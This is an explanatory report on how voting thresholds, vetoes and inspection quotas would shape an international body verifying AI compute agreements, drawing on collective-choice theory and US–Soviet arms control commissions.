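# Voting and Veto Rules in International Bodies That Verify AI Agreements

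## What do voting and veto rules decide in a verification body?

A verification body is an organisation or joint commission through which the parties to an agreement check each other's compliance. In arms control, for example, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons sends inspectors to chemical plants around the world, and the United States and the Soviet Union set up joint commissions to settle disputes over their nuclear treaties. The treaty behind such a body must set how many members have to agree for a decision to count, and this number matters most when one of the members is suspected of breaking the agreement.

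No international body exists to verify AI agreements. Proposals for one start with the chips and data centres used to develop AI. Developers train the most capable models on very large numbers of specialised chips, in data centres that can draw as much electricity as a city. Inspectors could count the chips and check where they are, look for undeclared data centres, and examine whether a training run (the long computation that produces a model) stayed under an agreed limit on computing power. A state can do part of this alone, using satellites and other monitoring tools of its own, which arms controllers call national technical means. But satellite images don't show what the chips inside a data centre computed. Finding that out requires access to the site or its records, which someone other than the inspectors has to approve.

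### Six decisions

The members of a verification body may have to make five separate decisions between a first suspicion and a penalty. They make a sixth kind of decision to keep the technical rules up to date.

1. Whether to open an inquiry. One member has spotted, say, a building with its own power supply that appears in no declaration, and wants an explanation. This costs little: questions go out and documents come back.
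2. Whether to authorise an inspection, which puts foreign officials inside a site that may hold commercial or military secrets.
3. What access the inspectors get, and who they are. The inspected state will want to protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its customers' data. Rules on managed access let it shield such items while still answering the inspectors' question. A state that failed to stop an inspection can still hollow it out at this point, by rejecting one inspector after another or by keeping the computer logs out of reach.
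4. Whether the facts amount to a violation. A training run that went 5% over the limit might be cheating, an accounting error, or a disagreement about how to count.
5. How to respond. The members might demand that a data centre shut down, suspend the offender's rights, or refer the case to the United Nations Security Council.
6. Whether to change the technical rules. Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computation, so a fixed limit on computing power restrains less each year. Nobody stands accused here, and a government that refuses is usually thinking about what a tighter limit would cost its own industry.

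Drafters can attach a different voting rule to each of these decisions. In a hypothetical body of ten states, any member could open an inquiry. An inspection could go ahead unless most members voted to stop it (a red-light rule), whereas a green-light rule would require most members to approve it. Technical staff could have a fixed number of hours to choose the inspectors and decide on access. Finding a violation could take seven votes and imposing a penalty eight, while a new computing limit might need the consent of all ten.

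Real treaties also set different voting rules for different decisions, so a veto may apply to some decisions and not others. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 41-member Executive Council takes most decisions of substance by two thirds of all its members. It needs three quarters to stop a challenge inspection, which is an inspection of a suspected site at another party's request. A formal amendment goes to a conference of all the parties and fails if any party votes against it.

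The decisions also depend on each other. If the suspect can block inspections, a low voting threshold for finding violations helps little, because few cases will reach that vote. If inspections are easy to start but findings can be vetoed, the body can gather facts but cannot formally judge them if the veto is used. This is still useful because each government learns the facts and can act on them on its own.

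### The voting rules

The same votes can produce different results under different rules. For example, ten states might vote on whether to approve the inspection of a data centre. In one ballot, seven vote for, one votes against and formally objects, and two abstain. In another, nine vote for and one abstains.

| Rule | What a decision needs | 7 for, 1 against, 2 abstaining | 9 for, 1 abstaining |
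|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of all members | 6 votes | passes | passes |
| Qualified majority, two thirds of all members | 7 votes | passes | passes |
| Qualified majority, three quarters of all members | 8 votes | fails | passes |
| Consensus | no formal objection | fails | passes |
| Unanimity | 10 votes | fails | fails |

Under unanimity, a decision passes only if every member votes for it, so a single abstention blocks it. Under consensus, a decision passes if no member formally objects, so members can abstain or stay silent without blocking it. This difference can be useful to diplomats, because a government that would never vote to inspect an ally may be willing to stay silent while others approve the inspection.

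A qualified majority is a required share of votes above one half, such as two thirds or three quarters. The share can refer to all members or only to those who vote, and this can change the result. If a ten-member body needs three quarters to approve an inspection, and seven members vote for it, one votes against and two abstain, the inspection fails when all members are counted (seven of ten) but passes when only votes cast are counted (seven of eight).

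A veto is the power of one member to stop a decision that others support. Every member has a veto under unanimity or consensus rules, but some treaties give it to only a few members. In the UN Security Council, a substantive resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can defeat it by voting against it. If two of the ten states in the example held such a veto, the result of a seven-to-one vote would depend on whether the opposing state was one of them.

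The last term is the default outcome, which is what happens if the body reaches no decision. Suppose the ten states need three quarters to act and only seven want the inspection. The inspection fails if it needs approval, but it goes ahead if three quarters must vote to stop it, even though no government has changed its mind. A veto protects the default, so it can help either the inspectors or the suspect. The default also matters for technical rules. When members cannot agree on a new computing limit, the old one normally stays, which favours whoever gains as that limit becomes less effective. Drafters could reverse this by writing in a limit that tightens every year unless members vote to keep it unchanged.

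### A body with two members

Many arms control commissions have had only two members, where most of these distinctions make no difference. Any rule that requires more than half the votes requires both states to vote yes. A simple majority of two is two. Two thirds of two is 1.33 and three quarters is 1.5, and both round up to two.

If state A suspects state B of hiding a data centre and their two-member commission decides by majority, B can block an inquiry by voting no. B therefore has a veto over the inquiry into its own conduct, even if the treaty never uses the word "veto". In a three-member commission, a majority is still two votes, so A and the third member can outvote B.

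Negotiators can remove this veto in several ways, each with a drawback. They can take inspections out of the vote and give each side a fixed number per year at places it chooses, as American and Russian negotiators did for nuclear weapons sites. This works well for inspections but much less well for finding a violation, because a quota doesn't resolve disagreements over what the evidence means. They can bar the accused state from voting, but in a body of two that leaves the accuser as the only judge, and each government knows it may be the accused next time. They can add a third party, such as a neutral chair or a technical panel with a casting vote, but then the two states will argue over who appoints it. They can also change the default so that an inspection goes ahead unless both states agree to cancel it, which means the state that asked for it can never lose the vote.

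This problem matters for AI because the United States and China lead the field, and one existing treaty draft puts them at the head of its coalition. Adding members solves the problem if they can outvote either state, but not if both states keep a veto. Either state might refuse to join without a veto, presumably because the others could outvote it.

### Withdrawal and refused access

Two other forms of refusal resemble a veto, and no voting rule can prevent either. A state can leave the agreement. Arms control treaties usually allow this after a notice period, often three or six months, after which the state's obligations end. A state can also remain in the agreement but refuse to admit inspectors, who have no means of forcing entry even if the body votes nine to one for an inspection.

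In 1993, the International Atomic Energy Agency asked North Korea for a special inspection of two sites at Yongbyon that the Agency suspected of holding nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and in March it gave notice that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. (It suspended the notice that June and left for good ten years later.) The Agency's voting rules could not make North Korea admit the inspectors. But no member of its Board of Governors has a veto, so in April the Board was still able to find North Korea in breach of its obligations and report it to the Security Council.

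Taking away a state's veto over inspections makes refusing one more damaging to that state, though it does not guarantee access. A state that vetoes an inspection is using a right under the treaty, so the other members still have only their original suspicion. If it has no veto and refuses an inspection they have properly authorised, it openly breaches the treaty, whatever the building contains. Withdrawing from the treaty is more damaging still, because it frees the other parties from their obligations towards that state and leads everyone to prepare for the worst.

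### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

The closest governments have come to a verification body for AI is a pair of arrangements between the United States and China, neither of which involves verification. The two sides held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during a round of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it, according to the Taiwanese news outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington the same month, the governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents.

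*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news report, quotes the separate texts issued by the two governments. Both give the purpose of the dialogue as to "exchange views on risks and benefits", and both cover the channel in one sentence. The White House version uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, and says the next exchange will take place "by" November, while the Chinese version says "in" November. Neither passage defines an incident, requires anyone to report one, grants a right to inspect anything, or sets out how to decide a dispute.

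Bessent said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. As described, the channel involves no vote, so there is no veto, and the government with the problem decides alone whether to send a warning. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks a hotline would help if AI agents from one country got into the other's infrastructure, but finds it unclear how either government would convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A government could give that assurance over a hotline, but checking it would require inspectors, or at least records that the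 other side trusts.

Some people on the Chinese side wanted more from the November AI dialogue with the United States. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from 玉渊谭天, an account belonging to China's state broadcaster, proposed that the two governments agree on what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report and how quickly, and what to do if a side fails to report. Responding to a failure to report would need a decision rule, because someone has to determine that a report was due and never came.

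The November talks produced less. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and pledged greater cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account relayed in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. His wording varied. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he refers to "any military decisions" in one sentence and a "major military operation" in another, which are very different promises. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that the understanding appeared in no written statement from the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported on 28 November that neither side had explained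 how it would work.

It is uncertain whether the dialogue met again. UDN reported that the next session would take place on the 27th, but no public account of it seems to have appeared by the following day. As far as the published record shows, neither the dialogue nor the channel has the power to inspect or a rule for making decisions, and neither looks likely to gain them soon. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". According to VOA, Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

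## What is gained and lost when more members must agree?

Requiring more members to agree lowers each member's risk of being outvoted, but it makes every decision harder to reach. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock set out this trade-off in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), a book about how a rational person would choose a group's voting rules before knowing what it will vote on.

### The trade-off

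Buchanan and Tullock's chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* plots two costs against the number of members who must agree. External costs are a member's expected losses from decisions others make against its interests. They are highest when any one member can act in the group's name, and they fall to zero under unanimity because each member can block whatever would hurt it. Decision costs are the time and effort needed to reach agreement, and they rise as more members must agree. The best rule for a given kind of decision minimizes the sum of the two costs.

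Their example of a very loose rule is a town where any resident can order street repairs and all taxpayers share the bill. Residents order too many repairs, because each one can get the whole benefit of a smooth street for a fraction of the cost. States could likewise order too many inspections if any one of them could do so at common expense. The state that asked would learn something about a rival's data centre, while the rival put up with the disruption and the other members paid most of the inspectors' wages.

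The difficulty of reaching a decision rises steeply as a voting rule approaches unanimity. When eight of fifteen members must agree and one demands too much in return, the others can seek another member's vote. When all fifteen must agree, no member can be replaced, so each can hold out for a concession. *Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton, 2015) describes how Turkey used this power in March 2011 in NATO, which decides by consensus. Turkey wanted NATO to take full control of the air campaign over Libya, partly to restrain France. France wanted political control to stay with a smaller coalition, so Turkey blocked NATO's operational planning.

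Buchanan and Tullock also count the loss from bargains that never happen, and for verification this is probably larger than the loss of negotiating time. Losing a few weeks of diplomats' time does little harm compared with missing an inspection, or holding it after the operator has wiped the servers. *The Rule of Unanimity* argues that a rational member would always want unanimity if deciding involved neither loss. *The Costs of Decision-Making* points out that dictatorship would be the most efficient rule if these losses were all that mattered.

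They expect different decisions to need different rules. Where a decision could take away rights that people already hold, such as the permitted uses of their land, they expect members to insist on near-unanimity or to prefer no collective decision at all. Governments may well feel the same about foreign inspectors in a data centre that does military work, and they can refuse to join. Sometimes the other governments give in to keep a reluctant one from staying out. Blake and Payton report that the founders of the International Bauxite Association accepted unanimity because Australia, the only developed country among them, wanted it.

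*Voting Rules in International Organizations* (2014), by the law professors Posner and Sykes, applies similar reasoning to states. It uses the term "exploitation costs" for what a state risks when others can outvote it. Posner and Sykes also predict that states with similar interests will accept looser rules, according to an informal literature survey by the research group Forethought, *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026). That prediction is discouraging for any body that includes both the United States and China, because their interests differ.

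Posner and Sykes consider all the major voting systems unsatisfactory and suggest quadratic voting, in which members buy votes at a total price that rises with the square of the number they buy. Members who care more about a decision can buy more influence over it. Posner and Sykes concede that the system may be too unusual for anyone to adopt soon. It also looks like a poor fit for verification, because a state hiding a training run would presumably pay more than anyone else to stop the inspection.

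### A council of fifteen

A small calculation shows how much the threshold can matter. Suppose a council of 15 members votes on requests to inspect data centres. Each member backs a justified inspection with probability 0.7 and an unjustified one with probability 0.3, and each decides independently of the others. These probabilities are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. If p is the chance that a member votes yes, then the chance of at least q yes votes is

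P(at least q) = Σ C(15, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(15 − k), summed over k from q to 15

where C(15, k) is the number of ways to pick k members out of 15. For a justified inspection, the chance of exactly eight yes votes is 6,435 × 0.7^8 × 0.3^7, or about 8%. Adding the chances of nine, ten and so on up to fifteen brings the total to 95%.

Under a red-light rule, the same formula gives the chance that enough members vote to stop the inspection. Each member votes to stop a justified inspection with probability 0.3 and an unjustified one with probability 0.7.

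| Votes needed | Justified inspection goes ahead | Unjustified inspection goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to approve (simple majority) | 95% | 5% |
| 10 to approve (two thirds) | 72% | 0.4% |
| 12 to approve (three quarters) | 30% | 0.01% |
| 15 to approve (unanimity) | 0.5% | almost zero |
| 10 to stop | 99.6% | 28% |
| 12 to stop | 99.99% | 70% |

Raising the threshold from a simple majority to two thirds prevents nearly all of the unjustified inspections that a simple majority would allow, but it also blocks 23 more of every 100 justified ones. Unanimity blocks nearly all inspections. Only one in 200 justified inspections goes ahead, even though each member is more likely than not to vote for it. Consensus requires only that no member objects, so if half of the members who would not vote yes stay silent, about 9% of justified inspections go ahead.

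Which of these rules is best depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose half of all requests are justified. If blocking a justified inspection is as bad as carrying out an unjustified one, a simple majority does the least harm of the six. If blocking a justified inspection is twenty times as bad, the best rule requires ten votes to stop an inspection. If carrying out an unjustified inspection is twenty times as bad, the best rule requires ten votes to approve one. Governments will disagree about these weights, since a state that expects to be inspected will worry more about unjustified inspections than a state that expects to request inspections.

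### Members who vote in blocs

The least realistic assumption in the calculation is that members decide independently. Governments vote with allies, and several may rely on the same intelligence. The table below replaces this assumption with three alternatives. In the first, the council consists of three blocs of five, and each bloc votes as a unit with the same probabilities as before. In the second, five allies of the inspected state always oppose the inspection while the other ten members decide independently. In the third, five allies of the accuser always support it while the other ten decide independently. Each cell gives the chance that a justified inspection goes ahead, followed by the chance that an unjustified one does.

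| Votes needed | Three blocs of five | Five always oppose | Five always support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to approve | 78%, 22% | 38%, 0.2% | 99.8%, 62% |
| 10 to approve | 78%, 22% | 3%, almost zero | 95%, 15% |
| 15 to approve | 34%, 3% | zero, zero | 3%, almost zero |
| 12 to stop | 97%, 66% | 99%, 35% | 100%, 100% |

If a council's fifteen members vote as three equal blocs, raising the threshold from a simple majority to two thirds changes nothing, because either rule requires two blocs to agree. Decisions by simple majority are also wrong much more often than if members voted separately, because the council has three opinions instead of fifteen.

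Loyal allies can make wrong decisions much more likely. Five allies of the inspected state cut the chance of a justified inspection under a two-thirds rule from 72% to 3%. Five allies of the accuser raise the chance of an unjustified inspection under a simple majority from 5% to 62%. When the council needs twelve votes to stop an inspection, any four members can guarantee that it goes ahead. The size of the largest reliable bloc therefore matters at least as much as the threshold, and drafters who set the threshold without estimating the size of that bloc could end up with a rule that never stops an inspection or never allows one.

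Agreement among members is also weaker evidence when an outsider may control them. *When consensus acquits*, a theoretical paper on courts that an outsider may have captured, points out that standard models of collective verdicts assume judges reach their views independently, so more votes to convict always mean guilt is more likely. If someone may control the judges, a unanimous verdict could reflect either clear evidence or that control.

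### Members who vote strategically

Even members with no allies to please may not vote as their own evidence suggests. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, used a mathematical model to show that a common defense of unanimous juries, that they rarely convict the innocent, can fail if jurors vote strategically.

Their argument also applies to a fifteen-member council that must be unanimous to find that a state broke its computing limit. A member whose own analysts think the state is innocent can change the outcome only if the other fourteen all vote to find a violation, because otherwise the finding fails anyway. But if fourteen other governments have concluded that the state is guilty, the member's analysts are probably wrong, so it may vote to find a violation despite their advice. The other fourteen can reason in the same way, however, and some of them may also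 be voting against their own evidence.

We can put rough numbers on this. Suppose each member's evidence points the right way 70% of the time, half of all accusations are true, and every member wants a finding of violation whenever guilt is more likely than innocence. Let s be the chance that a member votes for a violation although its own evidence points to innocence. A guilty state then gets each vote with probability 0.7 + 0.3s, and an innocent one with probability 0.3 + 0.7s. The members settle at the value of s where fourteen votes from the others point to guilt exactly as strongly as a member's own evidence points to innocence:

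((0.7 + 0.3s) / (0.3 + 0.7s))^14 = 0.7 / 0.3

The solution is s = 0.86, so members ignore exonerating evidence most of the time. The council finds a violation in 52% of true cases and 21% of false ones. Under a simple majority rule, those figures would be 95% and 5%. Members have no reason to vote strategically under majority rule here, because a vote decides the result only when the other fourteen split seven to seven, and then those votes cancel out. Under unanimity, adding members makes false findings more common. A council of three would wrongly find a violation 14% of the time, compared with 21% for the council of fifteen.

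People do behave like this to some extent. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), groups of three or six people faced a choice like a jury's. Under unanimity, a large fraction voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their private information pointed to innocence. But the groups' decisions matched the theory less well than the individual votes did.

This model fits a real council less well than a jury. It assumes that all members want the correct answer, whereas the accused state and its allies mostly want an acquittal. If any of them has a vote, the council will almost never unanimously find a violation, whether or not one occurred. Governments can also compare evidence before they vote, although they may be reluctant to share intelligence. The result matters most for a council that has excluded the accused and whose remaining members broadly agree on what they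 want. Such a council should not assume that requiring unanimity makes its findings more reliable.

### Votes that nobody can enforce

The discussion so far has assumed that a vote settles what happens, but no one can force a sovereign state to carry out a decision it opposed. In *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, Maggi and Morelli (2003) argue that this is why so many international organisations use unanimity despite its costs.

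They model a group of governments that repeatedly decide whether to do something together, and the joint action works only if every member takes part. Each member gets the same benefit from it, but the cost is low for some and high for others. Nobody knows in advance which side it will be on next time. Suppose, to put numbers on this, that fifteen governments each get a benefit worth 100 from a joint measure. It costs a supporter 50 and an opponent 190, so a supporter gains 50 and an opponent loses 90. With nine supporters, the group as a whole loses 90. With ten, it gains 50. If someone could enforce the vote, the best rule would therefore be ten votes out of fifteen. The general formula is

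q* = N × (high cost − benefit) / (high cost − low cost), rounded up

which here is 15 × 90/140 = 9.6, or ten votes.

Without an enforcer, an outvoted government can save itself 90 by refusing to take part. The model assumes that cooperation then collapses for good, so the government complies only if the future is worth more to it than the 90. Formally, it complies if

high cost − benefit ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × U

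where U is a member's average gain per decision under the rule, and δ (the discount factor) is how much the government values the next decision relative to the present one. If each member turns out to be a supporter with probability 0.7, U is about 11.5 under the ten-vote rule, and δ has to be at least 0.89. A government that expects to lose office soon, or that doubts the organisation will last, may well fall short of this.

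Unanimity avoids this problem because no member has to do anything it voted against, but it achieves very little. In this example, a member's average gain per decision drops from 11.5 to 0.24 because all fifteen governments are rarely in favour at once. But if δ is too low, 0.24 is the best the group can get.

A compromise between the two rules doesn't help in this model. If the threshold rises from ten votes to twelve, each outvoted government would still save 90 by disobeying, but the cooperation it would lose would be worth less. Maggi and Morelli conclude that the best rule that states will obey is either full unanimity or the rule they would choose if they had an enforcer.

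Several of their other results bear on a verification body:

- Majority rule is easier to sustain where decisions come often, because the next one is never far off. A council that handles requests every month should find it easier than one that meets only in a crisis.
- It's also easier to sustain when members tend to agree. One might expect such a group to manage well with unanimity, but members who agree get more from cooperating and so have more to lose by defecting.
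- For some values of δ, the best arrangement is unanimity on sensitive issues and majority rule on technical ones. A change to a computing limit may look technical, but it belongs with the sensitive issues if it could cost a country's AI industry billions.
- Payments to the outvoted members can help sustain majority rule, but they also tempt supporters to vote no in the hope of compensation.

How well this model fits AI verification depends on the decision. It fits a lower computing limit closely, because one large developer that ignored the limit could undo much of the benefit for everyone else. It fits inspections less well. The inspected state has to admit the inspectors, but most of the other fourteen only have to accept a decision they dislike, and their refusal to cooperate wouldn't ruin the inspection. The assumption that nobody knows which side it will be on is also doubtful, because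 the United States and China already know that most of the inspections would take place on their territory.

The argument for unanimity is much stronger for new obligations than for inspections. States can agree unanimously to an inspection rule when they join the treaty, then decide on individual inspections by majority.

### What international organisations have chosen

Blake and Payton collected the founding voting rules of 266 intergovernmental organisations set up between 1944 and 2005. According to Forethought's rounded figures, about 45% chose majority rule, 35% chose unanimity or consensus, and 20% chose weighted voting, in which some states have more votes than others.

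Security bodies stand out. In Blake and Payton's statistical model, an organisation that deals with international security is 48 percentage points more likely to use unanimity than a comparable one that doesn't. Size matters too. The predicted chance of unanimity is about 50% with five founding members and 25% with fifteen, and it's close to zero above forty. (These figures are for organisations without a major power among the founders.)

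The data are limited as evidence about verification. Blake and Payton recorded only the rule that each organisation's highest body uses for ordinary policy decisions, so the dataset would miss a separate rule for inspections, which an organisation may well have. They also left out organisations with fewer than three members, such as the joint commissions that the United States and the Soviet Union set up.

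The figures also cannot settle which theory is right. Small groups may choose unanimity because bargaining among five states is easy, as Buchanan and Tullock would expect. Maggi and Morelli also predict that organisations with unanimity will be smaller, but for a different reason. Perhaps the rule itself keeps some organisations small, if members with a veto are wary of admitting others who would have one. The link with security shows that governments like to keep a veto where security is at stake, but not whether those organisations would have worked better without it.

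The evidence on performance is thin. *Who performs better?* (Panke, Polat and Hohlstein, 2022) used a survey to compare 49 international organisations on how well they seem to solve problems and how legitimate their output seems. According to Forethought's summary, which gives no effect size, people who work at such organisations rated those with consensus rules as worse at solving problems. Forethought calls its review a rough note, which took about 20 hours and drew heavily on conversations with language models, so this finding needs checking before anyone relies on it.

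Even if the finding is right, consensus may not be the cause. States that distrust each other are more likely to insist on a veto, and they would probably struggle to solve problems under any rule. Opinions about an organisation are also different from its results, and after years of deadlocked meetings, staff may blame the rule for disagreements that already existed. *Decision-making in international organizations* (Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues, 2021) measured policy output instead, but a body can pass many decisions without solving many problems.

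A better test would follow organisations that changed their rule while their members and tasks stayed roughly the same. Maggi and Morelli mention two candidates: the international standards organisation, which gave up unanimity in the 1970s, and the European Union, which gave it up in several policy areas. But Blake and Payton find that such changes are very rare, and even a clear result about technical standards would be weak evidence about inspecting a rival's data centres.

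## How do two-state arms control commissions work when either side can refuse?

The United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) oversaw their nuclear treaties through joint commissions in which either state could block any decision. The commissions still settled many practical questions over several decades. The later treaties limited the harm a refusal could do by allowing routine inspections without the commissions' approval.

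| Commission | What its treaties limited | Treaty in force | On-site inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing Consultative Commission | Missile defences (ABM Treaty) and missile launchers (SALT I Interim Agreement) | ABM Treaty 1972–2002 | None |
| Special Verification Commission | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km (INF Treaty) | 1988–2019 | Annual quota until 2001 |
| Bilateral Consultative Commission | Long-range nuclear weapons (New START) | 2011–2026 | 18 a year for each side, none after March 2020 |

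### Equal delegations and no judge

Each government sent a commissioner, a deputy and a team of advisers to the Standing Consultative Commission. No third country took part, and there was no neutral chair to break a tie. Both sides also had to agree on the commission's regulations. The two commissioners signed a protocol adopting them in Geneva on 30 May 1973, and only they or their successors could amend them (Standing Consultative Commission, 1973).

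The commissions met in private. New START's commission kept its discussions confidential unless both sides agreed to release them, according to a 2010 State Department fact sheet, *Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)*, from the Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation. Its written agreements were public unless the two sides chose otherwise.

None of the commissions could rule that a state had violated its treaty. The ABM Treaty's commission was to "consider" questions about compliance and the INF Treaty's was to "resolve" them, but neither treaty gave anyone the power to decide if the two sides disagreed. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a study of arms control bodies for lessons about AI, describes the commissions of New START and its predecessor START I as deciding by consensus.

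Suppose American satellites photographed a strange new silo. The American commissioner would ask about it at the next session. The Soviet commissioner would take the question back to Moscow and return with an explanation, perhaps months later. The United States could accept the explanation, ask for more detail, or reject it. The two sides would write down any agreement they reached. Otherwise, each government would keep acting on its own reading of the treaty.

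Deadlock favours the accused state, which can carry on with the disputed activity while the talks drag on. The accuser can only respond outside the commission, by publishing its evidence, retaliating or leaving the treaty.

The later treaties required both sides to meet. The INF commission had to meet if either party asked, and New START required at least two sessions a year unless both agreed to fewer. A state could therefore lawfully reject every accusation, but it could not refuse to discuss them.

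### The Standing Consultative Commission

The 1972 agreements gave neither side a right to inspect anything on the ground, so each relied on its own satellites and other national technical means. The Interim Agreement allowed a state to put new launchers on submarines if it dismantled old ones, but the other side could confirm the dismantling by satellite only if crews destroyed the right parts and left the results in view. One of the commission's first jobs was to work out procedures for doing this, which the two governments signed in July 1974.

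The commission also dealt with lapses and misunderstandings. In early 1976, the Soviet Union acknowledged there that it was behind schedule in dismantling about 40 old launchers. It agreed to keep new missile submarines from starting sea trials until it caught up, which it did by June. The Soviet side complained that American crews had put large shelters over missile silos during construction work, and that its satellites couldn't see underneath. The United States made the shelters smaller in 1977.

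In both cases, the accused state could fix the problem without giving up much, because the launchers were obsolete and the shelters were only there to keep the weather out. Privacy probably also helped, since Moscow could admit a delay without confessing publicly.

The Krasnoyarsk radar was a much harder case. In 1983, American satellites found a huge radar under construction in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's borders and facing outwards, because a radar deep inside the country could help run a nationwide missile defence. This one stood hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and pointed across Soviet territory. Soviet officials insisted it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted, and also complained about American radars in Greenland and Britain.

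The commission never settled the matter. The United States declared a violation on its own, and the Soviet Union kept building the radar until October 1987. In September 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Americans that his government would dismantle it. The next month he admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar had violated the treaty.

The commission's rule was the same in 1983 and in 1989, so it cannot explain why Moscow changed its position. The change in the political relationship under Mikhail Gorbachev explains it much better. However, the rule did leave other governments to rely on the two superpowers' statements for six years. A neutral panel could probably have reached a finding within months, because the radar's location and direction were visible from space.

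### The INF Treaty's inspection quotas

The INF Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987, gave each side 185 short-notice inspections of listed missile bases and support sites over thirteen years: 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. The inspecting side chose which sites to inspect. The Special Verification Commission did not vote on these inspections, so the other side could not veto one that might expose a violation.

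The two sides still had to agree in the commission on which equipment inspectors could bring, how to use it and what to do when the treaty's text did not fit a particular site. Either state could obstruct agreement on these details, but its refusal did not cancel the other side's inspection quota.

By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. The inspection rights ended ten years later, but the treaty's ban had no end date, so it continued without on-site inspections. After 2003 the commission did not meet again until 2016.

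In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the treaty banned. Russia denied it. The United States called the commission together in November 2016 and again in December 2017. By the second meeting, American officials had publicly identified the missile as the 9M729. Russia then acknowledged that the missile existed but said its range was below 500 km. It also made its own accusations, including that American missile defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles.

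In January 2019, Russia showed foreign military officers what it said was the container for its 9M729 missile. The United States did not attend, arguing that seeing a parked launcher can't establish how far its missile flies. The United States gave notice of withdrawal from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty the following month, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

The political relationship had collapsed by then, but the treaty's design also mattered. The old inspection quotas would probably not have caught the missile even if still in force, because they covered listed sites and Russia was testing a new system elsewhere. The United States needed a right to inspect suspicious sites or watch a test. Without either, it could only put the question to a commission in which Russia could refuse.

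An independent finding would not have made Russia give up the missile, but it might have helped the United States persuade its allies. Much of the evidence was secret, and NATO did not publicly endorse the U.S. finding of a violation until December 2018. An AI agreement could run into the same problem if a state's best evidence of a hidden training run came from a spy or an intercepted message that it could not disclose.

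### How New START's quotas worked

Article XI of New START, the treaty between the United States and Russia on strategic offensive arms, gave each side "the right to conduct inspection activities". Inspectors made Type One inspections at bases for missiles, submarines and bombers, where they checked the declared numbers of deployed weapons and warheads. In Type Two inspections, they checked weapons that were not deployed, and confirmed that a state had converted or eliminated others and that formerly declared sites had not gone back into use.

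Under New START, each side could make up to ten Type One and eight Type Two inspections a year. Both made all 18 in 2011, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. The Arms Control Association gives a total of 252 by February 2018, the most the quotas allowed over seven years. The total was 294 by early 2019, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Despite Obfuscations, New START Data Shows Continued Value Of Treaty*, and 328 when the COVID-19 pandemic interrupted inspections in March 2020. Both countries evidently found the inspections worth making, even when relations were bad.

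The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) explains how a Type One inspection at a missile base worked. The host declared how many warheads sat on each deployed missile there. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads. Because the host didn't know which missile they would choose, a false declaration about any missile was risky.

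A simple calculation shows how much a small quota can achieve. If a fraction f of missiles carry more warheads than declared, and inspectors pick n missiles at random, the chance of finding at least one false declaration is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If the host has declared too few warheads at 10% of its bases, ten inspections have a 65% chance of finding at least one false declaration, and thirty inspections over three years have a 96% chance. This assumes that the host can't remove the extra warheads before the inspectors arrive. If the host could veto individual inspections, it could refuse only the visits to bases with false declarations, and the chance of finding one would fall to almost zero.

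New START's inspection method could also work for declared data centres. A state would report how many chips each site holds and what they are doing, and inspectors would check a few sites of their choice. The method would have the same weakness as it did under New START, where the quotas covered sites that a state had declared at some point and gave inspectors no right to enter a building that had never been listed. That gap was tolerable because missile silos and submarine bases are hard to hide from satellites. A data centre can look much like a warehouse, though it needs far more power and cooling.

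### What New START's commission decided

New START's commission let the two states change the treaty's protocol, which contains the detailed procedures, without going back to the US Senate. Article XV allowed this only if the change did not affect "substantive rights or obligations". Anything larger needed a formal amendment, which both countries had to ratify. In the United States, ratification required the consent of two thirds of the Senate, and the Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation presents this limit on the commission as a way of protecting the Senate's role.

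The commission reached eight numbered agreements between 2012 and 2017. The first, the Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Agreement Number 1* (2012), set out how each side would demonstrate the equipment for playing back telemetry, the data that a missile broadcasts during a test flight. Some of the later ones are just as detailed:

- Agreement 4 (September 2012) let inspectors use devices to check whether anyone had tampered with their stored equipment. The host had 30 days to accept or refuse a particular device and had to explain a refusal.
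- Agreement 5 (February 2014) dealt with the cover that American crews place over the front of a Trident II missile while inspectors count its warheads. An American crew would measure the cover's position twice in front of the inspectors, and the average had to be within three centimetres of an agreed figure.
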